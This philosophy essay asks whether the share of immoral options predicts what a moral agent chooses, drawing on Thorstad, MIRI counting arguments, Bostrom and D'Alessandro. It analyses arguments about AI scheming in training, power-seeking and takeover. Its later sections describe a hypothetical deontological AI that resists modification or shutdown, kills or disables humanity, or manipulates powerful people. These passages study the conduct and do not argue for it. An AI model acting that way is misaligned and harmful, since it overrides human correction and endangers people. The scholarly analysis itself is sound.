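# Does the number of immoral options predict what a moral agent will choose?

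## The inference from many immoral options to an immoral choice

A counting argument is an argument that something is likely because most possibilities are of that kind. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use such arguments to predict how an agent (a person or machine that chooses between actions) will behave. One possible version is that an agent will probably do something wrong because, at almost any moment, it could do many more wrong things than right ones.

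The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example in which that conclusion looks plainly mistaken. He imagines meeting an old lady who is about to cross the street. He can help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three of the four options are wrong, but he helps her, as anyone who knew those values would expect.

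An option is an action available to an agent in a given situation. It is impermissible, or immoral, if taking it would be morally wrong. The share of immoral options is the fraction of available options that are impermissible, which is three quarters here if one lists them as Thorstad does. His four numbers form a value function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it (economists call this a "utility function"). Permissibility is separate from value, so a robber who ranked the outcomes in the opposite order would still have the same three immoral options.

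If the list grows to 9,999 wrong options and one right one, the share of immoral options rises from 75 to 99.99 per cent. Thorstad still helps the lady if he values every added option at less than 1 and does whatever he values most. Adding options can change what he does only if he prefers one of them to helping, which depends on his values.

### Options, values and trained systems

Written out, the inference from options is short:

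- Premise: most of the options open to this agent are impermissible.
- Conclusion: this agent will probably take an impermissible option.

Inferring what an agent will choose from a list of options requires a further premise, that the agent is about as likely to take any one option as any other. People usually defend such a premise with the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give possibilities equal probability when one knows nothing that favours any of them. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one sixth. The rule does not apply in the street case, because the four numbers favour helping by a wide margin.

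The forum post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* illustrates the mistake with someone guessing how many children a stranger has. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.) The answer is a non-negative 32-bit integer, meaning a whole number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. About 99.98 per cent of those integers exceed one million, so the guesser concludes that the stranger probably has more than a million children. The claims about integers are true, but the guesser has replaced what they know, that this is a count of somebody's children, with a vaguer description that follows from it, and then reasoned from that description alone. The post calls this mistake diagnostic dilution. Losing the detail does no harm when the conclusion holds without it. For example, a doctor can prescribe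 medicines, so a doctor can probably prescribe a given drug. The same reasoning fails for a vet.

To describe Thorstad at the kerb as "someone with four options, three of them wrong" is to dilute in the damaging way, since the lost detail is the one that settles what he does. A commenter under the same post worked out what a person takes on by reasoning from the vaguer description. The commenter had AI systems in mind and meant to defend MIRI, but the result applies to the street as well. Let Y stand for being an agent who faces this list, X for being a moral agent who faces it, and A for doing something wrong. Those who do no wrong include at least the moral agents who do no wrong, so

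P(not A | Y) ≥ P(not A | X) × P(X | Y), so P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X).

If the four options are equally likely, P(not A | Y) is one quarter. If moral agents always help, so that P(not A | X) is 1, then they make up at most a quarter of the people in this position. On the longer list, they make up at most one in ten thousand. Giving the options equal probability therefore implies that good people become rarer as one thinks of more crimes they could commit, which nobody believes.

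A moral agent is one whose moral values guide its choices. A perfect moral agent has correct values and makes no errors, so the share of immoral options is irrelevant as long as one permissible option remains. An imperfect one has flawed values or sometimes fails to act on them. Thorstad counts himself as imperfect, admitting that he might bend his scruples from time to time but not abandon them for a great gain. If ordinary people are like this, their lapses cluster among small wrongs instead of being spread evenly across everything they could do. Any argument that the share of immoral options predicts choices therefore has to be about imperfect agents and has to be based on which wrongs they tend to commit.

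An objector can grant all of this and count something else. Thorstad helps because of the values he has, but perhaps he was lucky to get them. The inference from values runs:

- Premise: most ways of assigning these numbers to these outcomes put a wrong option on top.
- Premise: the agent could easily have had any of those value functions.
- Conclusion: agents much like this one will probably take an impermissible option.

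Four different numbers can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways. Helping gets the highest number in six of them, and a wrong option gets it in the other 18, which is three quarters, the same figure as before. The figures match because each option gets the highest number in equally many assignments. Whenever the numbers all differ, the fraction of assignments that favour wrongdoing therefore equals the share of options that are immoral. This makes the two inferences easy to confuse, but they rest on different assumptions. The inference from options assumes that the agent chooses as if at random. The inference from values allows the agent to follow its values with perfect consistency, but assumes that those values were themselves set at random. Thorstad rejects this assumption about his own values, on the grounds that other parents and another upbringing would not easily have made him want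 to rob old ladies.

With AI there is also the process that produces the agent. Training adjusts a system's internal settings over and over until the system scores well on a set of tasks, and many different settings may score equally well. Hence the inference from trained systems:

- Premise: of the systems that would score well in training, most would behave badly afterwards.
- Premise: training is about as likely to produce any one of them as any other.
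- Conclusion: training will probably produce a system that behaves badly.

One argument for expecting scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training to pursue other goals later, has this form. One can state it without listing any action the finished system will be able to take, and the share of immoral options is not part of it.

### Who argues from which count

Thorstad raises the number of options as an objection, which he then answers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) uses an example with helping, mugging, insulting and murdering, and gives no numbers. It says that the "sheer number of immoral acts available" does little to suggest that a moral agent will take one, which is a claim about the agent's options. The 2026 text says that the "sheer number of poor choices" does little to raise the agent's chance of being "constituted so as to take one of them",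 which is a claim about how the agent might have turned out. The later wording is better targeted because it answers the inference from values, which is the one his opponents use.

Those opponents are chiefly Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 proved theorems about the goals under which an agent does best by seeking power. In 2024 Thorstad wrote that a natural reading of their work is that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity because there are so many ways to do it. That reading is close to an option count, but Turner set out to show something slightly different. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the theorems, he warns readers that he will not tell them when to seek power for their own goals. He is describing a regularity "across different goals one might pursue". The number of outcomes that an action leaves open enters the mathematics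 by determining how many value functions favour that action. Thorstad makes the same distinction in his 2024 paper, a few pages before the street example. He points out that if an agent's beliefs about reward are fixed, what most rearrangements of those beliefs would favour is irrelevant. The theorems bear on behaviour only if designers or environments could easily have produced a different agent.

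Other well-known arguments also rely on counting goals or minds. Nick Bostrom, whose work Thorstad quotes, holds that some means are useful for "a wide range of final goals" and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asks his readers to picture a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny circle in one corner. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow discusses both in his draft *Instrumental Convergence?* and then supposes a superintelligent agent about which we know nothing. The principle of indifference is meant for cases like Gallow's, where we know nothing about the agent, but we do know something about the person in the street.

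In 2006, Yudkowsky described a similar error, which he called the *Giant cheesecake fallacy*. The argument is that a cleverer mind could bake a bigger cheesecake, so a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky wrote that this "leaps directly from capability to actuality, without considering the necessary intermediate of motive". Inferring which crimes a person will commit from the crimes they could commit also leaves out motive.

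In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that one can fail in many ways and succeed in only one, and cites the line that men are "good in but one way, but bad in many". He infers that missing the mark is easy and hitting it is difficult, but not that a virtuous person will probably miss. He considers virtue a state of character concerned with choice, so the many ways of failing help explain why it is hard to be good, but they don't determine what someone who is already good will do.

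In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger does argue from the share of harmful actions. He asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. The reader knows only that carrying out the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because a plan that succeeds at such a hard task usually involves acquiring capabilities that are dangerous in other ways. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and humans are both a resource and a threat. He allows that some successful plans are harmless, but says the danger is real for "the vast majority of them".

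This is a count of actions, or of sequences of actions, but it differs from the one in the street. It depends heavily on the condition that the plan succeeds, because a random writable plan would otherwise almost certainly achieve nothing. To connect the plans with the planner, Bensinger adds the premise that current AI research is on course to produce things that are, in the ways that matter, more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. In a note he concedes that neither is "a particularly good approximation for ML [machine learning] systems". His point is that people trust plans because most plans are weak, or because they come from human brains with a human psychology, and AI systems will have neither safeguard. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* proposed sampling instead from "simple low loss configs",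 meaning simple settings of a network that make few errors in training, which would turn the argument into a count of trained systems.

Bensinger and Thorstad both think that a planner's psychology can confine it to a small and mostly decent part of what it could do, but they disagree about whether AI systems will have anything that confines them in this way. Thorstad points to evidence that existing systems reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, and says that critics must argue for a deep deficit in understanding or motivation rather than assume one. MIRI's essay contains a possible reply, which is that a system can model humans well without being like a human, just as one can model clouds without being a cloud. Thorstad's evidence does not settle the disagreement because it bears more on understanding than on motivation, and the number of lethal plans does not settle it either.

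Elsewhere in the essay, Bensinger repeats a remark in the spirit of Nate Soares, also of MIRI, that there are many bad outcomes for every good one. He doesn't treat this as decisive, for the good reason that NASA launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once. In a conversation reproduced in the essay, Yudkowsky goes further and says that the less we trust arguments about the future, the more we should expect a "randomized configuration" of the Solar System, and almost none of those contain humans. This applies the principle of indifference to outcomes. Yudkowsky presents it as an intuition pump, not a fully valid argument, and adds that confidence in some argument about the future would raise the odds of a future with humans.

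### Why "impermissible" and "power-seeking" are different labels

Much of this literature counts actions or goals that involve power, whether or not they are wrong. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals, including by avoiding shutdown, and plenty of it is innocent. Thorstad says that he very much hopes for his monthly pay, and money is useful for nearly anything he might want. He would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Both the salary and the robbery would add to his power, but only the robbery is wrong. Murdering the old lady is the worst thing on his list, yet it would bring him no power, and he might well lose his freedom for it.

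In the sense that Turner and colleagues use, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever those are. Thorstad observes that an agent could seek power in that sense in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A theorem that most value functions favour power-seeking would therefore not establish that most of them favour anything impermissible. One would also have to know what the agent does to other people while gaining power, or what it does with that power afterwards.

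The label "power-seeking" can also depend on the agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He doubts that the claim helps much in predicting what agents will do, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. A large fortune may give more power than a large laboratory, or less, depending on the agent's goals. By contrast, robbing the old lady is wrong whether the robber wants the money for a laboratory or for alcohol.

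## Whether options can be counted at all

Calculating what fraction of an agent's options are immoral requires a rule for telling one option from another. Philosophers of action rarely offer one. According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), they usually start from a well-defined set of options and seldom ask why the agent has those options and not others.

Thorstad's list at the kerb has four entries, but "rob her" covers a great many things he could do. He could take her purse or her watch, with his left hand or his right, before she steps off the kerb or after. "Help her" covers just as many. Suppose one splits either entry, or both, into a thousand versions:

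| How one writes the list | Permissible options | Immoral options | Share of immoral options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, rob, blackmail, murder | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Robbing split into 1,000 ways | 1 | 1,002 | 99.9% |
| Helping split into 1,000 ways | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Both split into 1,000 ways | 1,000 | 1,002 | 50.05% |
| "Help her" and "commit a crime against her" | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If one splits helping into m versions and robbing into n, the share of immoral options is (n + 2) / (m + n + 2). By choosing m and n, one can bring this share as close as one likes to any number between 0 and 1.

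The street is the same in every row, and Thorstad, given his values, helps no matter which list is used. An agent who picked an entry at random would commit a crime 0.3 per cent of the time on one list and 99.9 per cent of the time on another, but describing the options in more detail doesn't change what an agent will do. This is a standard objection to the principle of indifference. Even when nothing we know favours any possibility, we can divide the possibilities up in several ways, and the principle gives different probabilities for each division. The same freedom is a problem for models of choice when an option is listed twice, and Thorstad uses it against the power-seeking theorems in a case he calls Dreamland.

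### Which descriptions pick out distinct options

The objection would lose its force if there were one correct way to divide up what an agent can do. Moral philosophers took up that question in the 1960s because of a puzzle about utilitarianism, here the view that one should do whatever produces the greatest balance of good over bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the puzzle to Hector-Neri Castañeda, who argued in 1968 that the view contradicts itself. Suppose a teacher would do the most good by opening the window and shutting the door. He ought to do both, so he ought to do each, so each must do more good than any alternative, including the other, which is impossible. Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if doing one rules out doing the other, and the teacher can do both.

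Thorstad's four acts fail this test, since the agent could help the old lady across and then rob her on the far side. To get options that exclude one another, we can list every combination of doing or not doing each act. If he can combine the acts freely, there are 16 combinations, and 14 of them (87.5 per cent) include at least one crime. The other two are helping without committing any crime, and doing none of the four. The original list left out the last option, walking past. It belongs there because, as Gustafsson (2024) explains in *Binary act consequentialism*, if the agent can avoid everything in a set of alternatives, the set omits something that bears on what he ought to do.

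Many sets meet both requirements, and they can differ over which acts are wrong and how many there are. Gustafsson imagines someone who can walk while talking, walk in silence or not walk. Walking while talking has the best outcome, not walking the second best and walking in silence the worst. If this person did walk, it would be in silence. Suppose that an act is wrong whenever some alternative has a better outcome. If the options are walking and not walking, then walking is wrong, not walking is right and the share of wrong options is one half. If "walking" is split so that the options are all three, then not walking becomes wrong, walking in silence is also wrong and the share is two thirds.

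A common solution is maximalism, which treats only maximally specific acts as relevant options. These are acts so detailed that the agent could not add any further voluntary act to them. This gives a rule for counting the options on the street, but the result depends on how many details Thorstad controls in each course of action. If helping leaves him ten independent yes-or-no details to settle, there are 1,024 ways of helping. If each of the three crimes leaves him eight, there are 768 ways of committing a crime, and 43 per cent of his options are immoral. With twelve details per crime, the share is 92 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and there is no reason to think that crimes with more details are more tempting.

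Gustafsson defends the opposite view, minimalism, which he traces to Jeremy Bentham. On this view, the only alternative to an act is not doing it, so options come in pairs. Whenever the two outcomes in a pair differ in value, exactly one of the two options is wrong, so the share of wrong options in that pair is one half, whether Thorstad could commit three crimes or 9,999. Bergström objected that minimalism can require two incompatible acts. The walker ought not to walk, because they would do so in silence, but also ought to walk while talking, because that is better than anything else they would do. Gustafsson replies that the walker can escape the conflict by walking and talking. It would then be true that they would talk if they walked, so they would no longer have a duty not to walk. I see nothing in this reply that helps with prediction.

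A share that is one half for saints and murderers alike cannot tell anyone which of them will commit a crime.

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) works out what counts as an option by considering people who are unsure what they can do. Jane, a hiker, comes to a raging creek that is mid-thigh deep. Wading across would be best, and she is able to do it, but she seriously doubts that she would make it. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. He concludes that an option must be something the agent is able to do and believes she is able to do, and that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He argues that decisions meet all three conditions, so an agent's options are the decisions she can make at that moment.

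This limits how finely options can be split, because someone who decides to help an old lady doesn't usually decide which foot to start with, though he could. It has a larger effect on which crimes count as options. Hedden mentions, without committing himself to it, Michael Bratman's theory that one can decide to do anything one does not believe one would fail to do after deciding. Suppose Thorstad is sure that he would lose his nerve before robbing, blackmailing or murdering anyone. Then he cannot decide to do any of these things, and his share of immoral options is zero. A hardened robber with no such doubts has all three crimes as options. The share would then be a fair guide to what each man does, but only because listing his options requires looking into his character.

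### Infinitely many options

Chappell argues in *Option Ranges* that any range of options is indefinitely large because possibilities are dense in the way speeds are, since there is always a third speed between any two walking speeds. On this view, a thousand is a low count of the ways to help.

If there are infinitely many ways of helping and infinitely many ways of robbing, counting them does not determine what share are robberies. Suppose the options of each kind could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Listing the two kinds alternately makes the share of robberies settle at one half, while listing nine robberies after each way of helping makes it settle at nine tenths, even though both lists eventually include every option.

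For quantities that vary continuously, mathematicians use a measure, a rule that gives sets a size as length does for stretches of a line. But one has to choose what to measure. Suppose that Thorstad can walk the old lady across a road ten metres wide at any speed from 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and that going faster than 1 metre per second would be wrong because she might fall. Two thirds of the range of speeds is then wrong. One could equally describe the same options by how long the crossing takes, from 5 to 20 seconds. The same options are wrong, those under 10 seconds, but they make up one third of that range.

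The best-known example of this problem is a paradox named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. It concerns a randomly drawn chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

- Choose two points on the rim at random and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the rim. The probability is 1/3.
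- Choose a direction from the centre, then a random distance along that radius, and draw the chord at right angles to it there. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer if it lies closer than that. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls within an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

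The three methods apply the principle of indifference to the chord's ends, its distance from the centre and its midpoint, respectively. Nothing in the question favours one of these over the others, so the principle leads to three incompatible answers. This objection is more serious than the one from splitting, because all three methods already describe the chord completely, and so insisting on the finest possible description does not answer it.

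### Bennett's count of ways of moving

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used a count of options for a different purpose, to separate making something happen from allowing it to happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he asks whether most of the ways the agent could have behaved would have led to the same result. If someone salts a slug and it dies, most of the other things they could have done would have left it alive, so their part in its death is positive, which roughly means that they killed it. If they leave it in the path of a car, most of what they could have done would also have ended in its death, so they merely allowed it. Sepielli's *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality* states the test in terms of the ways the agent could have moved her body. On this basis, Bennett argues that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it,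 because it makes no moral difference in itself whether few or most of those movements would have led to the harm.

Bennett thinks the count is often correlated with something that matters. If most of the ways a person could have behaved would have led to a harm, the harm was probably hard to avoid. That may hold as a rule of thumb, but it fails for the slug in the road, because only a few particular movements would save it and they take almost no effort.

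Warren Quinn objected to Bennett's test with two cases about a man called Henry. In the first, unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. In the second, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. Most people would say that Henry allows Bill to die by staying still in the first case and kills him by moving in the second. Bennett's test gives the opposite answers, because there are many ways of moving and only one of staying still. Bennett replied that one can kill by keeping still, as when someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates.

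Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is harder to answer. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to do so if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died on most of the ways Sassan could have behaved, so the test implies that Sassan merely let him die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* credits Fiona Woollard with a repair, which is to ask whether the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour would still have been true on most of the ways the agent could have moved. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved did not involve pulling the trigger, so the revised test implies that he killed Victor.

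The repaired test still depends on what "most" means. In Henry's case the choice of measure hardly seems to matter, because keeping perfectly still is a single point in a continuous range of movements, and any measure like length or volume gives a single point a size of zero. The choice matters more when Thorstad helps the old lady across. Suppose she falls if he takes her across at more than 1 metre per second, and he does. If we measure his options by speed, most of them would have made her fall, so he counts as merely allowing the fall, but if we measure them by crossing time, most would not, so he counts as making it happen. Even Henry's case changes if we measure movements by how often he makes them, because if he is a sentry who stands still nine minutes in ten, staying still makes up most of the range.

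### Measures taken from a process

Bertrand's question has a definite answer once we know how someone draws the chord. If she spins a pointer twice and joins the two places on the rim where it stops, the answer is 1/3. If she throws darts that land evenly over the circle and treats each as the midpoint of a chord, the answer is 1/4. A defender of counting can therefore say that the most natural measure is the one set by the process that generates the outcome.

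People who make counting arguments about AI have proposed measures of this kind. One is to write every possible goal as a string of binary digits and make shorter strings more probable. Another is to set the parameters of an enormous neural network at random and consider only the networks that turn out to be superintelligent. The proponents expect friendliness to humans to be extremely rare on both measures, and rare on almost any measure that wasn't built to favor it.

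Critics answer that "almost any measure" relies on a count of measures, which is open to the same objection. They also doubt that random strings or random settings tell us much about a process that selects. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs. Yet animals that intelligent commonly have legs, because evolution does not draw sequences at random. The critics argue that one has to study the training to find out whether it favours friendliness as strongly as evolution has favoured legs, and they do not claim to know that it does.

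A critic who refused to give any probability would be going too far. Suppose someone offers a billion dollars if Bertrand's chord is longer than the side and asks for one cent if it is shorter. Almost anyone would accept, and so would treat the probability of a longer chord as higher than about one in a hundred billion. Someone with a range of probabilities in mind, instead of a single figure, might accept that bet and still turn down bets at close to even odds. Bertrand's three answers all lie between 1/4 and 1/2, so someone who knew only that the chord came from one of his three methods could still place the probability in that range. Similarly, a count of options can be weak evidence if it comes out about the same on every measure that might describe the real process.

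In the street example, Thorstad's deliberation is the process that generates the choice. A measure based on that process assigns nearly all the probability to ways of helping, so the share of immoral options is close to zero no matter how finely we divide the crimes. But this share is just the probability that he will do something wrong. We would need to know how he is likely to choose before we could calculate it, so it cannot be evidence about how he will choose.

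A count can predict harm when something other than the agent's values spreads out the results. Suppose a surgeon with a tremor aims at one spot and her scalpel is equally likely to land anywhere within a millimetre of it. If nine tenths of that circle is artery, she will probably cut the artery, however good her intentions. The tremor determines how likely the blade is to land in each place, and one can study it without knowing anything about her morals. But the places where the blade might land are not her options, because she chooses only where to aim.

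## What moral theories say about the share and about the choice

Even when everyone agrees on how to list an agent's options, the share of immoral ones depends on which moral theory is correct. Under maximising consequentialism, an act is wrong whenever the agent could have done something with a better outcome. If exactly one of n options has the best outcome, the other n − 1 are wrong, so the share of immoral options is (n − 1)/n. That is 90 per cent for ten options, and it approaches 100 per cent as n grows. But a perfect moral agent knows which option is best and takes it, so its probability of doing wrong is zero for every n.

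Other theories permit more options. On a satisficing view, an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, even if a better one was available. Deontologists hold that some kinds of act, such as killing or stealing, are wrong not just because of their outcomes, and many of them think we may do more or less as we like within those constraints. Suppose Thorstad has six options at the kerb. He can help the old lady and carry her shopping (an outcome worth 2), just help her (1), stand still (0) or commit one of the three crimes, all with much worse outcomes.

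| Moral theory | What a perfect agent may do | Share of immoral options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising consequentialism | Help and carry the shopping | 83% |
| Satisficing, with 1 as good enough | Help, with or without the shopping | 67% |
| Constraints against the three crimes | Help, with or without the shopping, or stand still | 50% |
| A duty to do as little as possible | Stand still | 83% |

The duty in the last row sounds absurd, but Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that common deontological principles lead to it. William D'Alessandro sets out their reasoning in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Everyday actions slightly change when other people conceive children, and so change which people come to exist. Whoever acts is therefore a partial cause of everything those people go on to suffer. Many deontologists think the reasons against causing harm are much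 stronger than the reasons for causing benefits, and stronger than the reasons against allowing harm. These premises imply that we should avoid almost all action. Mogensen and MacAskill don't endorse that conclusion, but use it to press deontologists to revise their views. D'Alessandro responds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm.

The first and last rows have the same share, but a perfect agent carries the shopping in one and ignores the old lady in the other. Predicting what such an agent will do requires knowing which options are permissible, and that can't be worked out from the share.

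The one exception is when every option is wrong, because then even a perfect agent will do wrong. A crude rule can easily make every option wrong. Almost any act carries some tiny risk of killing someone, so an absolute ban on risking a death would forbid nearly everything, including driving to the supermarket. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a way to avoid this for AI systems that obey absolute duties. The agent multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability and rounds the result. Suppose one killing counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest hundredth. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the agent may drive. The same risk of killing a billion people comes to −1,000, so it still counts. The agent chooses the act with the best rounded total and breaks ties by choosing the act expected to do the most good.

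This ranking always has a top option, so the agent always has one to take. But the top option can depend on what the agent has already done. Barrington notices that someone could split an act that is certain to kill into a thousand acts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and every one would round to zero. He suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance of risk. The share of immoral options would then rise over the day even if the available acts stayed the same.

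### Acts that a good person would not consider

All of these figures count robbery as an option for Thorstad in the same sense as for a robber. In *Moral incapacity*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2010) discusses people of whom we say, usually as praise, that they could not do such a thing. He describes this kind of incapacity as an expression of moral life. He sets aside, as a simpler case, the person who could not have done something because it would never have entered his head. He writes that this can be a virtue but also a failing, "for instance a kind of feebleness".

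Roman Altshuler explains the rest of Williams's account in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013). Someone too disgusted to eat the brain of a living monkey has a psychological incapacity and would fail if he tried, whereas someone with a moral incapacity will not try. People usually know about their psychological incapacities before they start deliberating, so they don't consider those acts. A moral incapacity typically emerges as the conclusion of deliberation. In Altshuler's example, a constable asks an honest butler whether his master is at home, and the butler finds that he has to say yes. Many honest people would have lied, and the butler may not have known until then that he couldn't.

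This makes it awkward to use moral incapacities to shorten the list of options. Lying is on the butler's list before he deliberates, and by the time we can cross it off, he has made his choice and there is nothing left to predict. Altshuler does think that incapacities support predictions. He thinks his inability to defraud a friend to please his supervisor is nearly as good a reason to expect that he won't do it as his inability to fly is to expect that he won't fly. But only people who know him well can use that reason. Being incapable of a wrong also doesn't always reflect well on the agent, since a man too timid to speak to strangers may be unable either to rob the old lady or to offer her his arm.

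John McDowell argues instead that a good person can be fully aware of the wrong options and give them no weight. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, illustrates this with a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. A virtuous woman behind him knows she could pocket it unseen, but his unnoticed loss is what stands out to her, so she gives the money back. In McDowell's terms, the requirement to return the money silences the attractions of keeping it rather than outweighing them, because in this situation they are not reasons for her at all. Someone who is merely self-controlled also judges that she ought to return the bill, but the money still attracts her and she has to fight the wish to keep it. Someone weaker has the same struggle and keeps the money.

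Several philosophers find McDowell's idea of silencing implausible. Simon Blackburn complained that a person who is never tempted would have a "god-like nature" that nobody can approach. Jeffrey Seidman describes a shopkeeper who can save his family's business only by dishonesty, and asks why he worked so hard to keep the shop if losing it would be no real loss to him. Vigani replies that critics interpret silencing too broadly. McDowell claims it only where virtue clearly requires something, and the shopkeeper can recognise that his life will be worse in other respects without treating this as a reason to cheat.

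Whether virtue silences temptations or outweighs them matters less for the perfect agent, who returns the money either way, than for everyone else. The woman who struggles might keep the money if she faced an extra temptation. But ten ways of pocketing the bill all appeal to the same desire for money, so listing them separately gives her no more to resist. An option would add to the temptation only if it also appealed to another desire, such as a wish to humiliate the man.

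*The effects of thinking the unthinkable*, a post on the Personalist Project, a philosophical blog, suggests that merely discussing wrong options can do damage. It quotes Williams on the good person who finds some acts "unthinkable", and objects to ethics teachers who invite students to consider when they might commit such acts. The writer believes this weakens students' principles. If so, discussing a long list of crimes could make someone more likely to commit one, but because the discussion changed her values, not because the crimes outnumbered the decent options. The post offers this as an opinion about teaching and gives no evidence that students behave worse afterwards.

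### Bostrom's proposals for a moral superintelligence

The size of the permissible set has little practical importance for most people, since they would not commit the crimes outside it anyway. It becomes important if someone builds a powerful agent to act only within that set, a possibility Nick Bostrom considers in *Superintelligence* (2014). Haggstrom (2014) explains in a blog post that under Bostrom's "moral rightness" proposal, a superintelligent AI should work out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and adopt it as its values. Under Bostrom's alternative, "moral permissibility", the AI should find out which actions are permissible and choose among them according to what humanity would want on reflection.

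How far the two proposals differ depends on how many actions are permissible. Bostrom imagines that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that an action is permissible only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If a single action is best, it is the only permissible one, so both proposals require the AI to take it, whatever humanity would want. That action might be to turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever substance produces pleasure most efficiently. D'Alessandro reports that Bostrom would rather set aside a small corner of the universe for human beings, even if that slightly reduced total value. Bostrom accepts that this means not always putting moral permissibility first.

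The share is a poor guide to this danger. If a satisficing view is true instead, and leaving people a corner of the universe is good enough, then adding that one option to the permissible set could save everybody while hardly changing the share. The danger depends on whether the permissible set contains an option that humans could live with.

Ernest Davis (2014) disputes Bostrom's view that implementing ethical behaviour is especially difficult in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. Even if Davis is right, the utilitarian case still applies, because the AI in it has learned morality perfectly.

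### Moral reasons to accept or resist shutdown

Avoiding shutdown, like seeking power, need not be wrong. An AI that runs a hospital's ventilators, for example, should not switch itself off before somebody else takes over. D'Alessandro also argues the reverse, that an AI can do what morality permits and still be unsafe. He calls an AI morally aligned only if plausible moral rules largely guide its behaviour, and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. If consequentialism is true, a consequentialist AI that sacrifices many human test subjects for a greater good may be moral, but it is not safe. A dishonest, abusive chatbot is not moral, but it may be safe if it can reach only a few thick-skinned researchers.

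D'Alessandro argues that standard versions of deontology are dangerous, even though deontology looks like a better basis for safety because it is largely about not harming people. One of his arguments starts from the principle that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing pain is a harm, this principle permits having a child only when the benefits are dramatically greater than the harm. The argument's final premise is that the benefits of a typical life are not that much greater, and its conclusion is that having children is wrong.

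An AI that accepted this conclusion might just refuse to help with fertility treatment, or shut itself down. But its developers would probably replace a system that refused too many requests. If it expects them to use it, or a modified version that it regards as its future self, to help create vast numbers of new beings, it has a moral reason to resist modification. If it wants to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might kill or disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid a high chance of helping to create 10²³ or more. If it is forbidden to commit any wrong to prevent later ones, it could still try to persuade a small number of powerful people that humanity should stop having children, and it might be extremely persuasive.

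D'Alessandro also finds problems with other forms of deontology. Some philosophers deny that the deaths of many are worse than the death of one, and a few of them would decide whom to save by flipping a coin weighted by the number of people in each group. An agent that followed this rule would let humanity die out one time in three if it had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population.

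Thorstad is much more optimistic about what a moral learner would do. He writes that a superintelligence could reliably conclude that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and capacity for moral learning were far from perfect. He also doubts that capable systems will pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal was to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. Like his other evidence about language models, this is better evidence of understanding than of motivation, since the model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation.

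Thorstad's claim is plausible as a comparison between those two outcomes, since few people hold moral views on which disempowering humanity is better. It is less secure in D'Alessandro's cases, where the AI thinks that if it accepts shutdown, a successor will do something even worse, so it doesn't see itself as choosing between those two outcomes. In Bostrom's utilitarian case, the claim fails for a perfect learner, which would correctly conclude that it ought to replace us.

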